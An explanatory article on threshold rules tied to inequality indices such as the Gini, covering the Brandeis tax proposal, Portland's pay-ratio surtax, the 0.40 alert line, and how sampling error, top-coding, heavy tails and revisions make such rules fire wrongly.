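# Threshold rules on noisy measures of inequality and other social indicators

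## What a threshold rule on a social index is

A threshold rule triggers an action when an index is above a fixed value and not otherwise. A law might raise the top income tax rate in any year when a measure of inequality passes 0.40, or lengthen unemployment benefits once the jobless rate passes a set figure. A designer could also write such a rule into the instructions of an artificial agent that manages a budget.

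A threshold rule on a social index has five parts. The first is a value, something people care about but cannot measure directly, which here is mostly economic equality. An index expresses that value as a number. The threshold is the level of the index above which the designers want something done, and the action is what is then done, such as a tax, a transfer or an official warning. The fifth part is an estimate of the index, which a statistical office makes from a household survey or tax records. The rule has to use this estimate because nobody knows the true value of the index, meaning the figure the office would get if it measured the whole population without error under the stated definition.

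Since the estimate can differ from the true value, it helps to distinguish the threshold from the cutoff, which is the value of the estimate at which the rule acts. Designers often set the two equal without thinking about it, but they don't have to. Estimates also change after publication. Real-time data are the figures available when an official applies the rule, and revised data are the later, corrected figures for the same period.

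### The Gini index

The most familiar index of inequality is the Gini index, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). It equals half the average gap between two randomly chosen people, divided by the mean. Haddad, Mahler and colleagues (2024), in *The World Bank's New Inequality Indicator*, write it as

$$G = \frac{1}{2\bar{x}N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}|x_i - x_j|$$

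where $N$ is the number of people, $x_i$ is the income of person $i$ and $\bar{x}$ is the mean income.

Suppose five people have incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 (in thousands), with a mean of 40. The ten pairs have gaps of 10, 20, 30, 90, 10, 20, 80, 10, 70 and 60, which add up to 400. The double sum counts every pair twice, so it comes to 800, and dividing by $N^2 = 25$ gives an average gap of 32. Half of that is 16, and 16 divided by 40 is 0.40. If the richest person reports 95 instead of 100, the true value is still 0.40, but the estimate drops to 0.39.

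Many publications, including the World Bank's, multiply the Gini index by 100, so 0.40 becomes 40 and a change of 0.01 is called "one Gini point".

The Gini has two advantages for a rule. It is widely known, and moving money from a richer person to a poorer one always lowers it (as long as the two do not trade places), which is not true of simple ratios between the top and the bottom. But Haddad and colleagues consider it hard to explain, and it does not split neatly into inequality between regions and inequality within them. They also find that the common alternatives rank countries in almost the same order, with rank correlations against the Gini of 0.968 to 0.999. The choice of index may therefore matter less than where the threshold is set and what the survey measures.

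### Two rules tied to inequality

In December 2011 the law professors Ian Ayres of Yale and Aaron Edlin of Berkeley proposed a "Brandeis tax," named after the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, who had warned of concentrated wealth. Their index was the average income of the top 1 percent divided by the income of the median household. According to ABA Journal's *Law Profs*, the Internal Revenue Service would compute the ratio each year for the previous year. If it exceeded 36, the agency would create a new tax bracket for the top 1 percent, with a rate just high enough to bring the after-tax ratio back to 36. The tax would apply only to income above the cutoff for the top 1 percent, about $330,000 at the time. The rule has a single threshold, but the size of the tax depends on how far the ratio exceeds it.

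The threshold of 36 was the latest reading of the ratio, for 2006. In 1980 the ratio had been 12.5. In *A tax on inequality*, the statistician Andrew Gelman asked why two people who seemed to think the rich already had too much would freeze the ratio at its current level and not at 30, 20 or 15. A reply under his post, written in the name of the proposers, said that they would happily have had less inequality, but that a threshold of 36 would bind only in the future and so would meet less resistance than an immediate tax rise. The threshold was a bargaining position and was not based on any finding about democracy or growth.

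The Brandeis tax remained a proposal, but in December 2016 Portland, Oregon, enacted a rule that applies to individual companies. The findings in the City of Portland's *Ordinance No. 188129* discuss national inequality and identify the growth of chief executives' pay as a major cause. The ordinance uses the ratio of a chief executive's pay to the median employee's pay as its index. This ratio had just become available because a 2015 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires public companies to report it.

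The City of Portland's *Pay Ratio Surtax*, an administrative rule of September 2017 that was still on the city's website in May 2026, sets two thresholds for publicly traded companies. A company with a pay ratio of at least 100 to 1 pays an extra 10 percent of its city business licence tax, and one with a ratio of at least 250 to 1 pays an extra 25 percent. The sums are modest because the surtax is a percentage of the tax due, not of profits. A company that owes $60,000 in licence tax pays $6,000 more if it reports a ratio of 200 to 1 or 249 to 1, and $15,000 more at 250 to 1. The surtax rate does not rise any further above that ratio. The licence tax itself rose from 2.2 percent of profits in 2016 to 2.6 percent of net income, the rate given in Daily Tidings' *Portland Expands Business Tax Relief to 10,000 More Small Companies*.

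The Nation's *This City Just Came Up With a Novel Way to Fight Inequality* quotes the economist Branko Milanović, who called the surtax apparently "the first tax that targets inequality as such". That description is generous, because the index covers pay inside one firm, and a city can grow more unequal while every firm's ratio stays the same. The surtax raised roughly what the city expected. Officials had forecast up to $3.5 million a year. In preliminary results for 2018 that The Nation later reported, 153 of the first 337 companies processed owed the surtax, and it had raised $2.4 million, with about another million to come. The council had also hoped companies would change what they paid their chief executives, but these figures can't show whether any did.

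### Where the 0.40 line comes from

The best-known threshold for the Gini index, 0.40, has no known author, unlike Portland's 100 and the Brandeis tax's 36. Officials were already using it by March 2001, when China's premier, Zhu Rongji, cited a 1999 survey that put his country at 0.39, "close to the international danger level", as the South China Morning Post's *Closing the income gap becomes a top priority* reported. *State of the World's Cities 2008/9*, by the United Nations agency for cities, UN-HABITAT, labels 0.40 the "International alert line" in a table and gives the agency's own research division as the source. The accompanying text calls 0.40 "moderately unequal" but also describes it as the point at which governments should treat inequality as urgent. It adds that societies differ in how much inequality they tolerate.

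The 0.40 threshold then spread by repetition. Haddad and colleagues list reports from UNICEF, the World Health Organization, a UN research institute and the World Bank that treat values above 0.40 as high or undesirable. One report justifies this as "commonly recognized" and another as "a rule of thumb". In 2024 the World Bank made the number of countries with a Gini index above 40 (on a scale of 0 to 100) one of its headline indicators. The count was 52 out of 169, down from 77 in 2000.

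Haddad and colleagues looked for a level of inequality past which other outcomes start to get worse, and judged the evidence "very limited and not sufficient to suggest a single threshold". They support a line at 0.40 on two other grounds. Roughly the most unequal third of countries since 2000 fall above it, and in a poll of World Bank staff who work on poverty and inequality, the median answer to "what is high?" was 0.40 for consumption and 0.45 for income. But a line that marks off the top third moves with the data, and in the 1990s it would have been at about 0.45.

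Tao, Wu and Li (2014), in *Rawls' Fairness, Income Distribution and Alarming Level of Gini Coefficient*, argue that 0.40 has no basis in economic theory and try to derive a better alarm level. They model a competitive economy that can settle into many different allocations of income. They interpret the philosopher John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity as a claim about probability, so they treat each allocation as equally likely and look for the income distribution that the largest number of allocations share. This is the exponential distribution. Its Gini index can be at most 0.5, so they set the alarm level at 0.5 or more. They also find that 0.40 is close to the average across countries, and that two standard deviations above the average is higher than 0.5.

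The paper's proposed replacement is hard to accept, though the negative half of the paper is more convincing. The replacement depends almost entirely on the equal-likelihood assumption. Even if one grants that assumption, the result shows only that a fair process could produce an index of 0.5, not that harm begins there. The two-standard-deviation line marks rare values, which are not necessarily dangerous.

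Others propose a much lower threshold. UNU-WIDER's *Are China and India highly unequal countries?* mentions an earlier proposal that the richest tenth should receive no more than the poorest 40 percent together, which corresponds to a Gini index of about 0.28, and a recent proposal to set the threshold at 0.25. Serious proposals therefore range from 0.25 to above 0.50.

The claim that crossing the line brings unrest has also been directly disputed in the case of China, the country that took it most seriously. In 2011 the sociologist Martin Whyte, who had directed a national survey of Chinese attitudes in 2004, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that current patterns of inequality were mostly a source of stability for the regime. Opinion data from one country cannot settle the matter, but they count against a universal danger level. The 0.40 line is best described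 as a convention that is adequate for sorting countries into groups but weak as the sole reason for a tax.

### Why people want automatic rules, and what they give up

Even if the thresholds are arbitrary, a fixed rule has advantages over letting a legislature look at the figures each year and decide. The first is commitment. As the reply to Gelman explains, people more readily accept a tax that might fall on someone later than one that falls on them now, and once the rule is law, inaction no longer blocks the tax. A future legislature can still repeal it, but has to do so openly. A rule is also faster, since an agency can compute a ratio and apply a bracket without waiting for a new bill. Finally, a published rule is predictable. A company in Portland can work out its surtax before its board sets the chief executive's pay, and the council's hope that shareholders would press for smaller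 pay gaps depends on shareholders being able to make the same calculation.

The drawback is that the rule ignores everything the index leaves out. The earlier set of five incomes, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, has the same mean (40) and the same Gini index (exactly 0.40) as the set 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80. A rule on the Gini index therefore treats them alike, even though one person is far ahead of the rest in the first set and one person has no income in the second. According to Quartz's *The main metric economists use to measure inequality is deeply flawed*, Greece and the United Kingdom also had the same Gini index in 2015, but the richest tenth had 13.8 times the income of the poorest tenth in Greece and 4.2 times in the United Kingdom.

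The number also leaves out how the gaps arose. UN-HABITAT's report distinguishes equality (having the same) from equity (a fair distribution of opportunities). It says that people tolerate gaps they attribute to effort better than gaps they attribute to unfair treatment, and that it bases its solutions on equity. But because equity is difficult to measure, it measures income and shelter instead. Most designers of a threshold rule will make the same substitution, and they should at least disclose it.

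An inequality index also depends on whether it counts income or consumption. Poorer countries mostly survey what households consume and richer ones what they earn, and income is usually more unequal. In 2021 the Philippines had an index of 40.7 for income and 37.3 for consumption, so it was above the World Bank's line on the first measure and below it on the second. UNU-WIDER reports a larger gap for India. In a 2012 survey there, income inequality was 51.5 and consumption inequality was about 13 points lower. Neither figure is a mistake, so a rule such as "inequality above 0.40" is incomplete unless it specifies the quantity, such as income or consumption.

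### The running example

To see what measurement error does to such a rule, it helps to fix one simple case. A government decides to raise its top tax rate in any year when the Gini index of income is above 0.40. Its statistical office publishes one estimate a year,

$$\hat{G}_t = G_t + e_t, \qquad e_t \sim N(0,\ 0.01^2)$$

where $G_t$ is the true value in year $t$ and $e_t$ is a random error. The errors follow a normal distribution, average out to zero and are independent from one year to the next. Their standard error, the typical size of the random difference between estimate and true value, is 0.01, so about two estimates in three land within 0.01 of the truth and about 19 in 20 within 0.02. To begin with, the cutoff equals the threshold. Real errors are less tidy than this, but the size is not far-fetched: Haddad and colleagues mention an earlier World Bank report that ignored changes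 of up to one Gini point because they are typically not statistically significant.

Error in the estimate can cause a false trigger, where the rule acts although the true value is below the threshold, or a missed trigger, where it fails to act although the true value is above. When the true value is very close to the threshold of 0.40, the estimate is on the wrong side nearly half the time. One defence is a guard band, a deliberate gap between the threshold and the cutoff that allows for the error.

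The tax rate may also flip back and forth while little changes in the economy. Between 2000 and 2022, 51 countries crossed the World Bank's high-inequality threshold of 40, and 22 of them did so more than once. Russia entered the high-inequality group in 2004, left in 2009, came back in 2012 and left again in 2014. Some of these moves reflected real changes, while others came from changes in the surveys or from tiny differences near the threshold. Such flips are more disruptive when they change a tax rate than when they only change a label. Designers can reduce them with hysteresis, which sets a higher value for switching the action on than for switching it off, or with a minimum dwell time, a period after each switch during which the rule may not switch again.

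Finally, a rule gives people a reason to manipulate the estimate. A government that doesn't want to raise the tax may be able to avoid it by changing how its statisticians measure inequality, without reducing inequality. In 18 countries with income and consumption surveys for the same year, Haddad and colleagues found that the Gini was on average 4.5 points lower for consumption than for income. In the running example, a drop of that size would be more than four standard errors.

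## Where the error in an inequality estimate comes from

The running example assumes a standard error of 0.01. Anyone writing a real rule has to estimate the error, usually with an error budget, which lists everything that can separate the estimate from the true value and gives the size and, if possible, the direction of each error. Even small errors matter when the index is close to the threshold. The U.S. Census Bureau's Gini index of household income stayed within 0.005 of 0.40 from 1971 to 1979, according to *Income Gini Ratio for Households by Race of Householder, All Races* on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. A rule with a cutoff of 0.40 would have switched on in 1972, when the index was 0.401, off by 1974 (0.395) and on again in 1977 (0.402). A different sample of households could easily have put the 1972 figure below 0.40.

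### Sampling error

A survey covers only some households, so a second survey of the same kind would give a slightly different Gini. Statisticians can estimate the standard error from a single sample by linearisation, the jackknife or the bootstrap.

Linearisation starts from the effect of one extra person on the index, which statisticians call that person's influence. Dufour and He (2025), in *Nonparametric methods for comparing distribution functionals for dependent samples*, use it to get standard errors for the Gini and many other measures. For the Gini, their expression is equivalent to

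$$\psi(x) = \frac{E|x - X|}{\mu} - G\left(1 + \frac{x}{\mu}\right)$$

where $E|x - X|$ is the average gap between the income $x$ and everyone else's, $\mu$ is the mean income and $G$ is the Gini index. Adding a person with income $x$ to a sample of $n$ people moves the estimate by about $\psi(x)/n$. The standard error then follows from the average squared influence:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi(x_i)^2\right)}$$

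For the incomes 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 from the earlier example, the influences are 0.25, 0, −0.15, −0.20 and 0.10. The poorest person has more influence than the richest because a rich person widens the gaps but also raises the mean that the formula divides them by. The average squared influence is 0.027, so in a large population with equal numbers of people at these five incomes, a simple random sample of 270 people gives a standard error of 0.01. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people, or 1,080. Real incomes are more spread out, so surveys need larger samples for the same precision.

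The jackknife needs no formula for the influence. The analyst recomputes the Gini $n$ times, leaving out a different person each time, and works out the standard error from how much the results vary:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat{G}_{(-i)} - \bar{G}\right)^2}$$

Here $\hat{G}_{(-i)}$ is the estimate without person $i$, and $\bar{G}$ is the average of these estimates. For the bootstrap, the analyst draws $n$ people at random from the sample, with replacement, computes their Gini, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error. On large samples without extreme incomes, the three methods give nearly the same answer.

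The plain Gini formula also gives slightly low values in small samples. Dufour and He mention a correction by Russell Davidson, who multiplies the estimate by $n/(n-1)$. With 50 households, this raises an estimate of 0.400 to 0.408, which matters for a town or a district. The change is negligible with 5,000 households.

All of this assumes that the office picks each household independently. Most surveys pick neighbourhoods first and then interview several households in each, which saves travel. Neighbours tend to have similar incomes, so a tenth household from the same neighbourhood adds less information than one from elsewhere. The usual approximation is to multiply the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of households per neighbourhood and $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbours. With 10 households per neighbourhood and a correlation of 0.05, the variance is 1.45 times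 as large and the standard error 1.2 times. The sample of 270 would have to grow to about 390 to compensate. An analyst who uses the jackknife or the bootstrap on data from such a survey should drop or redraw whole neighbourhoods, because dropping or redrawing single households makes the standard error too small.

### How precise the American figures are

The Census Bureau's Gini for household income was 0.485 in 2023 and 0.488 in 2024, according to FRED. The bureau bases it on the Current Population Survey and tests changes at 90 percent confidence. The 0.003 rise did not pass that test in the 2024 edition of the bureau's *Income in the United States*. Two years earlier, the bureau had reported the fall from 0.494 to 0.488 as a decrease. If that fall did pass the test, the smallest change the survey can detect is between 0.003 and 0.006. Treating the years as independent, this implies a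 margin of error (at 90 percent confidence) of roughly 0.002 to 0.004 for a single year, or a standard error of 0.001 to 0.003. This rough range suggests that a large national survey can measure the Gini several times more precisely than the survey in the running example.

Inequality estimates are less precise for smaller areas. The Census Bureau's American Community Survey goes to 3.5 million households, enough to publish a Gini index for every state. According to The Independent's *Income inequality dipped and fewer people moved* (2025), the index fell by nearly half a percent nationally from 2023 to 2024 and by 4 percent in South Dakota, the largest fall of any state. From a starting value of 0.45, a 4 percent fall would be 0.018. The state's demographer suggested that incomes at the bottom and in the middle may have grown faster than those at the top. That may be right, but part of the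 fall is probably sampling error. South Dakota has fewer than a million people, so its sample is small. In the state with the largest measured change, sampling error is also likely to have added to the real change.

Testing many states at once produces false positives. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Household Income in States and Metropolitan Areas* (2025) reports that the Gini fell in nine states and rose in one. At the bureau's usual 90 percent confidence level, about five of the fifty states would show a statistically significant change even if inequality had not changed anywhere. The imbalance between falls and rises suggests that some of the falls were real, but the test results don't show which ones. A government that applied one threshold rule to every state would have the same problem.

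The two surveys also give different results for the country as a whole. Between 2023 and 2024, the Gini fell in the American Community Survey but rose slightly, though not significantly, in the Current Population Survey. Median household income in 2024 was $81,604 in the first survey and $83,730 in the second. The Census Bureau runs both surveys, so a rule that refers only to "the Census Bureau's Gini index" does not specify which estimate to use.

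### Rich households and top-coding

A larger sample does not help if it still leaves out people with unusual incomes. Suppose 1,000 people have the five incomes above in equal numbers, and one more person has an income of one million (1,000 in the units above). The Gini is 0.400 without that person and 0.413 with them. If the millionaire refuses to be interviewed, the office estimates 0.400, and a rule that applies above 0.40 is not triggered. Interviewing ten times as many people would not change this if the millionaires among them also refused.

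Refusals can raise or lower the estimate, depending on the incomes of the people who refuse. Someone with the mean income of 40 has an influence of −0.20, so losing many such people raises the estimate slightly. Refusals by people with very high incomes lower it, and each one has a much larger effect. Under-reporting at the top also lowers the estimate, as when the richest person in the earlier example reported 95 instead of 100.

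Some offices also top-code incomes, recording every income above a ceiling as the ceiling itself, to protect privacy or limit the effect of mistyped figures. With a ceiling of 250, the millionaire stays in the data but the Gini comes out at 0.402, so most of the difference disappears. Top-coding also reduces the standard error, because the highest incomes cause much of the variation between samples. In an error budget, the capped estimate therefore looks more precise even though it is further from the truth.

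To combine a bias with a standard error, statisticians usually add their squares and take the square root. A bias of 0.013 and a standard error of 0.01 give a typical total error of 0.016. Quadrupling the sample halves the standard error to 0.005, but the total only falls to 0.014. After that, the office would do more good by spending money on comparing the survey's top incomes with tax records than on more interviews. Tax records have gaps too, since some people under-declare or do not file, but the comparison at least provides an estimate of the bias.

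### The choice of definition

Differences between definitions of income are often larger than any of these errors. The table shows four official series for the United States, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The family series comes from FRED's *Income Gini Ratio of Families by Race of Householder, All Races* and leaves out people who live alone or only with non-relatives. The U.S. Census Bureau adjusts another series for household size, because two people living together need less than twice the income of one. The World Bank's series comes from FRED's *GINI Index for the United States*.

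| Series | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, households, before tax | 0.494 | 0.488 | 0.485 | 0.488 |
| Census Bureau, families, before tax | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.452 | 0.456 |
| Census Bureau, adjusted for household size | – | 0.467 | 0.465 | – |
| World Bank | 0.397 | 0.417 | 0.418 | 0.418 |

In 2024 the World Bank's figure was 0.07 below the Census Bureau's household figure, a gap of seven standard errors in the running example. In 2021 the gap was almost 0.10. With a cutoff of 0.40, a rule based on the World Bank's series would have been off in 2021 and on from 2022, while a rule based on any of the Census series would have been on in every year shown.

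The World Bank and Census household series also moved in opposite directions between 2021 and 2022, and taxes probably explain much of this. The U.S. Census Bureau (2023) found that over the same year its Gini fell 1.2 percent before tax but rose 3.2 percent after tax. During the pandemic the government had paid stimulus cheques and larger tax credits, which count as income only in the after-tax measure. When those programmes ended, after-tax inequality went back up. The World Bank's series also rose that year, as expected if it too reflects taxes and credits.

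If a rule raises the top tax rate, a before-tax index gives little sign of whether the policy is working, because the tax increase barely moves it, at least at first. An after-tax index does respond, but it contains an extra source of error. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Post-tax Income Inequality Rose From 2009 to 2024* (2025) explains that interviewers do not ask households how much tax they owed or which credits they received. The bureau estimates these amounts by applying federal and state tax rules to each household's reported income and characteristics. If a household doesn't claim a credit it is entitled to, the estimate may include money it never received. Taxes have a large enough effect for such errors to matter. In 2024, a household at the 90th percentile had 12.6 times the income of one at the 10th percentile before tax and 9.9 times after tax.

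These differences become errors when a rule meant to track one definition uses an estimate of another, or when the office changes its definition but the threshold stays the same.

### Heavy tails

The standard error formula also assumes that the variance of the highest incomes is finite. In *Gini estimation under infinite variance*, Fontanari, Taleb and Cirillo (2017) work out what happens when it isn't. They describe the top of the distribution with a tail index $\alpha$, which measures how quickly people become rarer as incomes rise. The share of people with more than $x$ falls roughly in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$. With a tail index of 3, one in eight people above a given high income has more than twice that income, compared with almost one in two when the index is 1.1. Below 2 the variance is infinite. In practice, a few enormous incomes then dominate any calculation, and the next sample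 may contain one larger than all the rest.

In that case the usual Gini estimate is too low in most samples, because they contain none of the very largest incomes. An occasional sample includes one and overstates inequality by a lot. This skews the errors, so the familiar range of two standard errors on either side is no longer a reliable measure of uncertainty. The estimate converges on the true value as the sample grows, but slowly and from below. Fontanari and colleagues simulated this with a Pareto distribution, the standard model of heavy-tailed incomes. They used a tail index of 1.1, which gives a true Gini of 0.833, and drew 100 million samples at each size.

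| Sample size | Average estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.711 | −0.122 |
| 10,000 | 0.750 | −0.083 |
| 100,000 | 0.775 | −0.058 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.790 | −0.043 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.802 | −0.031 |

Even ten million observations leave a bias three times the standard error in the running example.

A tail index of 1.1 is an extreme case, though, and closer to wealth than to income. For a Pareto distribution the Gini equals $1/(2\alpha - 1)$, so a Gini of 0.40 corresponds to a tail index of 1.75. The variance is still infinite at that index, but the problem is much milder. By the paper's theorem, errors in large samples shrink in proportion to $n^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$. Halving them takes about five times the sample at a tail index of 1.75, eight times at 1.5 and 64 times at 1.2, compared with four times when the variance is finite. Real incomes usually follow a Pareto distribution only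 near the top, so a national Gini of 0.40 does not imply infinite variance. The designer of a rule on income should therefore check the tail index, and should expect infinite variance to be a problem if the rule is on wealth instead.

Fontanari and colleagues' preferred remedy is to fit a Pareto distribution to the data by maximum likelihood and calculate the Gini from the fitted tail index. In their simulations this estimate had no bias at any sample size. But the simulated data were exactly Pareto, which is the best case for the method, and they acknowledge the risk of choosing the wrong distribution. The paper's bias table is safer evidence than its claim that, at a tail index of 1.2, the usual estimate needs at least 80 million observations to fall within 0.02 of the true Gini as often as a fitted estimate from 100 does. That claim is hard to reconcile with the paper's own formula, which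 gives the fitted estimate a standard error of 0.12 in that case, so that it misses by more than 0.02 nearly nine times in ten.

When no distribution fits well, they suggest a correction that adds back the distance between the estimate's most likely value and its average. It helped at every tail index they tried, most of all in samples of up to 1,000. They advise caution, however, because the correction depends on the tail index, which the analyst has to estimate from the same few large incomes.

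### Errors in the change from year to year

A government will often want to know whether inequality has risen since last year as well as whether it is above 0.40. The running example treats the errors in different years as independent, but many surveys interview some of the same households again. Dufour and He list the Current Population Survey among them. If the errors in two years are related, the variance of the measured change is

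$$\text{Var}(\hat{G}_2 - \hat{G}_1) = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\,\text{Cov}(\hat{G}_1, \hat{G}_2)$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard errors in the two years. With standard errors of 0.01 and independent errors, the 95 percent margin on a change is 0.028. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 0.020, because a household that made the first estimate too high tends to do the same to the second, and the two errors partly cancel.

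Dufour and He tested different confidence intervals for such changes in simulations. A 95 percent interval should contain the true change in 95 percent of repeated samples. Intervals that accounted for households that appear in both samples came close to this rate and were reasonably narrow. Conventional intervals, which treat the two samples as independent, were sometimes much too wide and sometimes missed the true change too often. Intervals based on the normal distribution worked well for realistic income distributions but poorly for heavy-tailed ones. The bootstrap helped, except where the variance was very large or infinite, the situation Fontanari and colleagues warn about.

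For analysts who don't know how the two samples are related, Dufour and He offer a more cautious method that builds a separate interval for each year and takes the range of all changes consistent with both. With standard errors of 0.01, two 97.5 percent intervals give a margin of about 0.045 on the change, however the errors are related. That is more than twice the margin of 0.020, but the interval was reliable in all their simulations and reasonably efficient in some cases with extremely heavy tails.

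Interviewing the same households twice doesn't help a threshold rule, because the rule compares a single year's level with a fixed cutoff. It can even make the rule stay wrong for longer than it would with independent errors. If the repeated households push the estimate above 0.40 this year when the true value is below it, they are likely to push it the same way next year.

### Revisions and the finished budget

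Statistical offices revise published figures when late tax records arrive, a new census changes the weight given to each household, or someone finds a processing mistake. The Census Bureau's September 2025 article gave the ratio of the 90th to the 10th percentile of before-tax income in 2024 as 12.6. A year later, KSL's *American incomes finally top pre-pandemic levels, fighting against inflation all the way* (2026) gave the 2024 ratio as 12.7 and the 2025 ratio as slightly above 13. The two figures for 2024 may differ because of a revision or only because the ratio was calculated differently.

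Even a change of 0.1 can alter the result of a close comparison. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Harmful 2025 Republican Reconciliation Law Left Millions of Children out* (2026) described the after-tax ratio for 2025, 10.01, as the widest in the 17 years of the series. The bureau had put the 2024 ratio at 9.9, so a change of about 0.1 in either figure could mean that 2025 was not a record.

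An error budget should keep revisions apart from sampling error and bias, because each needs a different remedy.

| Kind of error | Typical sources | Effect on a rule at 0.40 | Does a larger sample help? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Which households are in the sample; clustering by neighbourhood | Wrong in some years, in either direction | Yes, four times the sample halves it | Larger samples, averages over several years, a guard band |
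| Lasting bias | Rich households that refuse or under-report; top-coding; heavy tails; an estimate that uses a different definition from the rule | Wrong in the same direction year after year | No, or very slowly in the case of heavy tails | Tax records, a fitted tail, a definition written into the rule, a cutoff shifted by the estimated bias |
| Later revision | Late records; new population weights; corrected mistakes | Right on the first figure and wrong on the final one, or the reverse | No | A rule that names the release it uses, a wait for later data, a record of past revisions |

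## How often the rule fires wrongly

Once a designer has a standard error, a short calculation shows how likely the rule is to act at any true value of the index. The rule acts when the estimate exceeds the cutoff $c$. Since the estimate is the true value $G$ plus an error $e$, this happens when $e$ is larger than $c - G$. Dividing both sides by the standard error $\sigma$ turns the error into a standard normal variable $Z$, so

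$$P(\text{rule acts} \mid G) = P\left(Z > \frac{c-G}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{G-c}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The last step relies on the symmetry of the normal distribution. In the running example the cutoff and the threshold are both 0.40 and the standard error is 0.01, which gives these probabilities:

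| True Gini | Distance from cutoff, in standard errors | Chance that the rule acts | Chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | −2 | 2.3% | 2.3% (false trigger) |
| 0.39 | −1 | 15.9% | 15.9% (false trigger) |
| 0.395 | −0.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% (false trigger) |
| 0.40 | 0 | 50% | – |
| 0.405 | 0.5 | 69.1% | 30.9% (missed trigger) |
| 0.41 | 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% (missed trigger) |
| 0.42 | 2 | 97.7% | 2.3% (missed trigger) |

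The chance of a false trigger depends only on how many standard errors the true value is below the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.40 and a standard error of 0.002, which is about what a large national survey achieves, a true value of 0.39 is five standard errors below and almost never causes a false trigger. The chance reaches 15.9 percent only when the true value is 0.398. But an index can stay close to the cutoff for years, as the American household Gini did for most of the 1970s. If the true values were within 0.005 of 0.40 throughout, a rule based on a measure with a standard error of 0.01 would have had a 31 to 69 percent chance of acting each year.

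A lasting bias $b$ in the estimate changes every probability in the table, because the formula becomes $\Phi((G + b - c)/\sigma)$. In the earlier example, missing the millionaire lowered the estimate by 0.013. With that bias and a true value of 0.41, the chance that the rule acts, as it should, falls from 84 percent to 38 percent.

### Repeated readings

A government that applies the rule every year risks a false trigger each time. If the true value stays at 0.39 and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false trigger in $n$ years is $1 - (1 - 0.159)^n$, which is about one half after four years and 82 percent after ten. Even if the true value stays at 0.38, where a single reading triggers the rule falsely only 2.3 percent of the time, the ten-year chance is 21 percent.

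If the errors persist from one year to the next, as they do when a survey returns to the same households, the chance of at least one wrong firing in ten years is lower. The expected number of wrong years is still 1.6 in ten for a true value of 0.39, but they cluster, so some governments would have none in a decade and others would have several in a row.

Applying the rule to many places at once has a similar effect. If fifty states all had a true value of 0.39, about eight would falsely trigger it each year.

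### How many triggers are false

So far the calculation starts from a known true value. An official who has just seen the rule act wants to know the reverse, which is how likely it is that the true value is really above 0.40. That depends on which true values are common. Suppose that over a long period, or across many regions, true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Out of 1,000 readings, the expected numbers are:

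| | True value above 0.40 | True value below 0.40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule acts | 124 | 61 | 185 |
| Rule does not act | 35 | 780 | 815 |
| Total | 159 | 841 | 1,000 |

The rule fires in 61 of the 841 cases in which the true value is below the threshold (about 7 percent). These 61 false triggers are about 33 percent of all 185 triggers. The rule also misses 35 of the 159 cases in which the true value is above the threshold (about 22 percent). A supporter of the rule could accurately cite the 7 percent and a critic the 33 percent, so anyone who quotes a "false positive rate" should say what it is a percentage of.

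False triggers outnumber missed cases here because true values just below 0.40 are more common than true values just above it. If the mean were 0.42, missed cases would outnumber false triggers. More precise data reduce both kinds of mistake. With a standard error of 0.005, 17 percent of triggers are false and the rule misses 13 percent of true cases. With a standard error of 0.002, both figures are about 6 percent.

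The same reasoning applies to a single estimate. Suppose the office publishes 0.42, two standard errors above the cutoff of 0.40. Given the spread of true values assumed here, the best guess of the true value is 0.412, because part of the estimate's distance from the mean is probably error. The chance that the true value is below 0.40, making the trigger false, is 9 percent. This is about four times the 2.3 percent obtained by ignoring how rare such high values are.

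### Countries close to a line

*Classification, Detection and Consequences of Data Error* (Wolff, Chong and Auffhammer, 2011) applied this kind of calculation to the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) computes from income, health and education. At the time, the UNDP classed countries with scores below 0.5 as "low", those from 0.5 to 0.8 as "medium" and those from 0.8 upwards as "high". It had not designed these categories to have legal or financial effects, but others used them that way. From 2001, the drug company Merck gave discounts of up to 90 percent to countries in the low category and 75 percent to those in the medium one.

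Wolff and colleagues measured the error by comparing each country's index as the UNDP first published it with the index recalculated from the data available in 2006. They used the formula in force at the time for both figures, so only the data differed. A country's typical gap averaged 0.026 and ranged from 0.004 for the United States to 0.069 for Syria. They then used the normal distribution to calculate the chance that each country belonged in a different category.

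Brazil, with an index of 0.79 and a standard error of 0.02, had a 37 percent chance of being in the wrong category. South Africa had a larger standard error, 0.07, but only a 3 percent chance, because its index of 0.65 was far from both cutoffs. In total, about 10 of the 99 countries, or 11 percent, were probably in the wrong category because of data error. This share is fairly high partly because countries had bunched up around the two cutoffs. In 1990 the developing countries were spread roughly evenly across the scale, but by 2006 their distribution had sharp peaks near 0.5 and 0.8.

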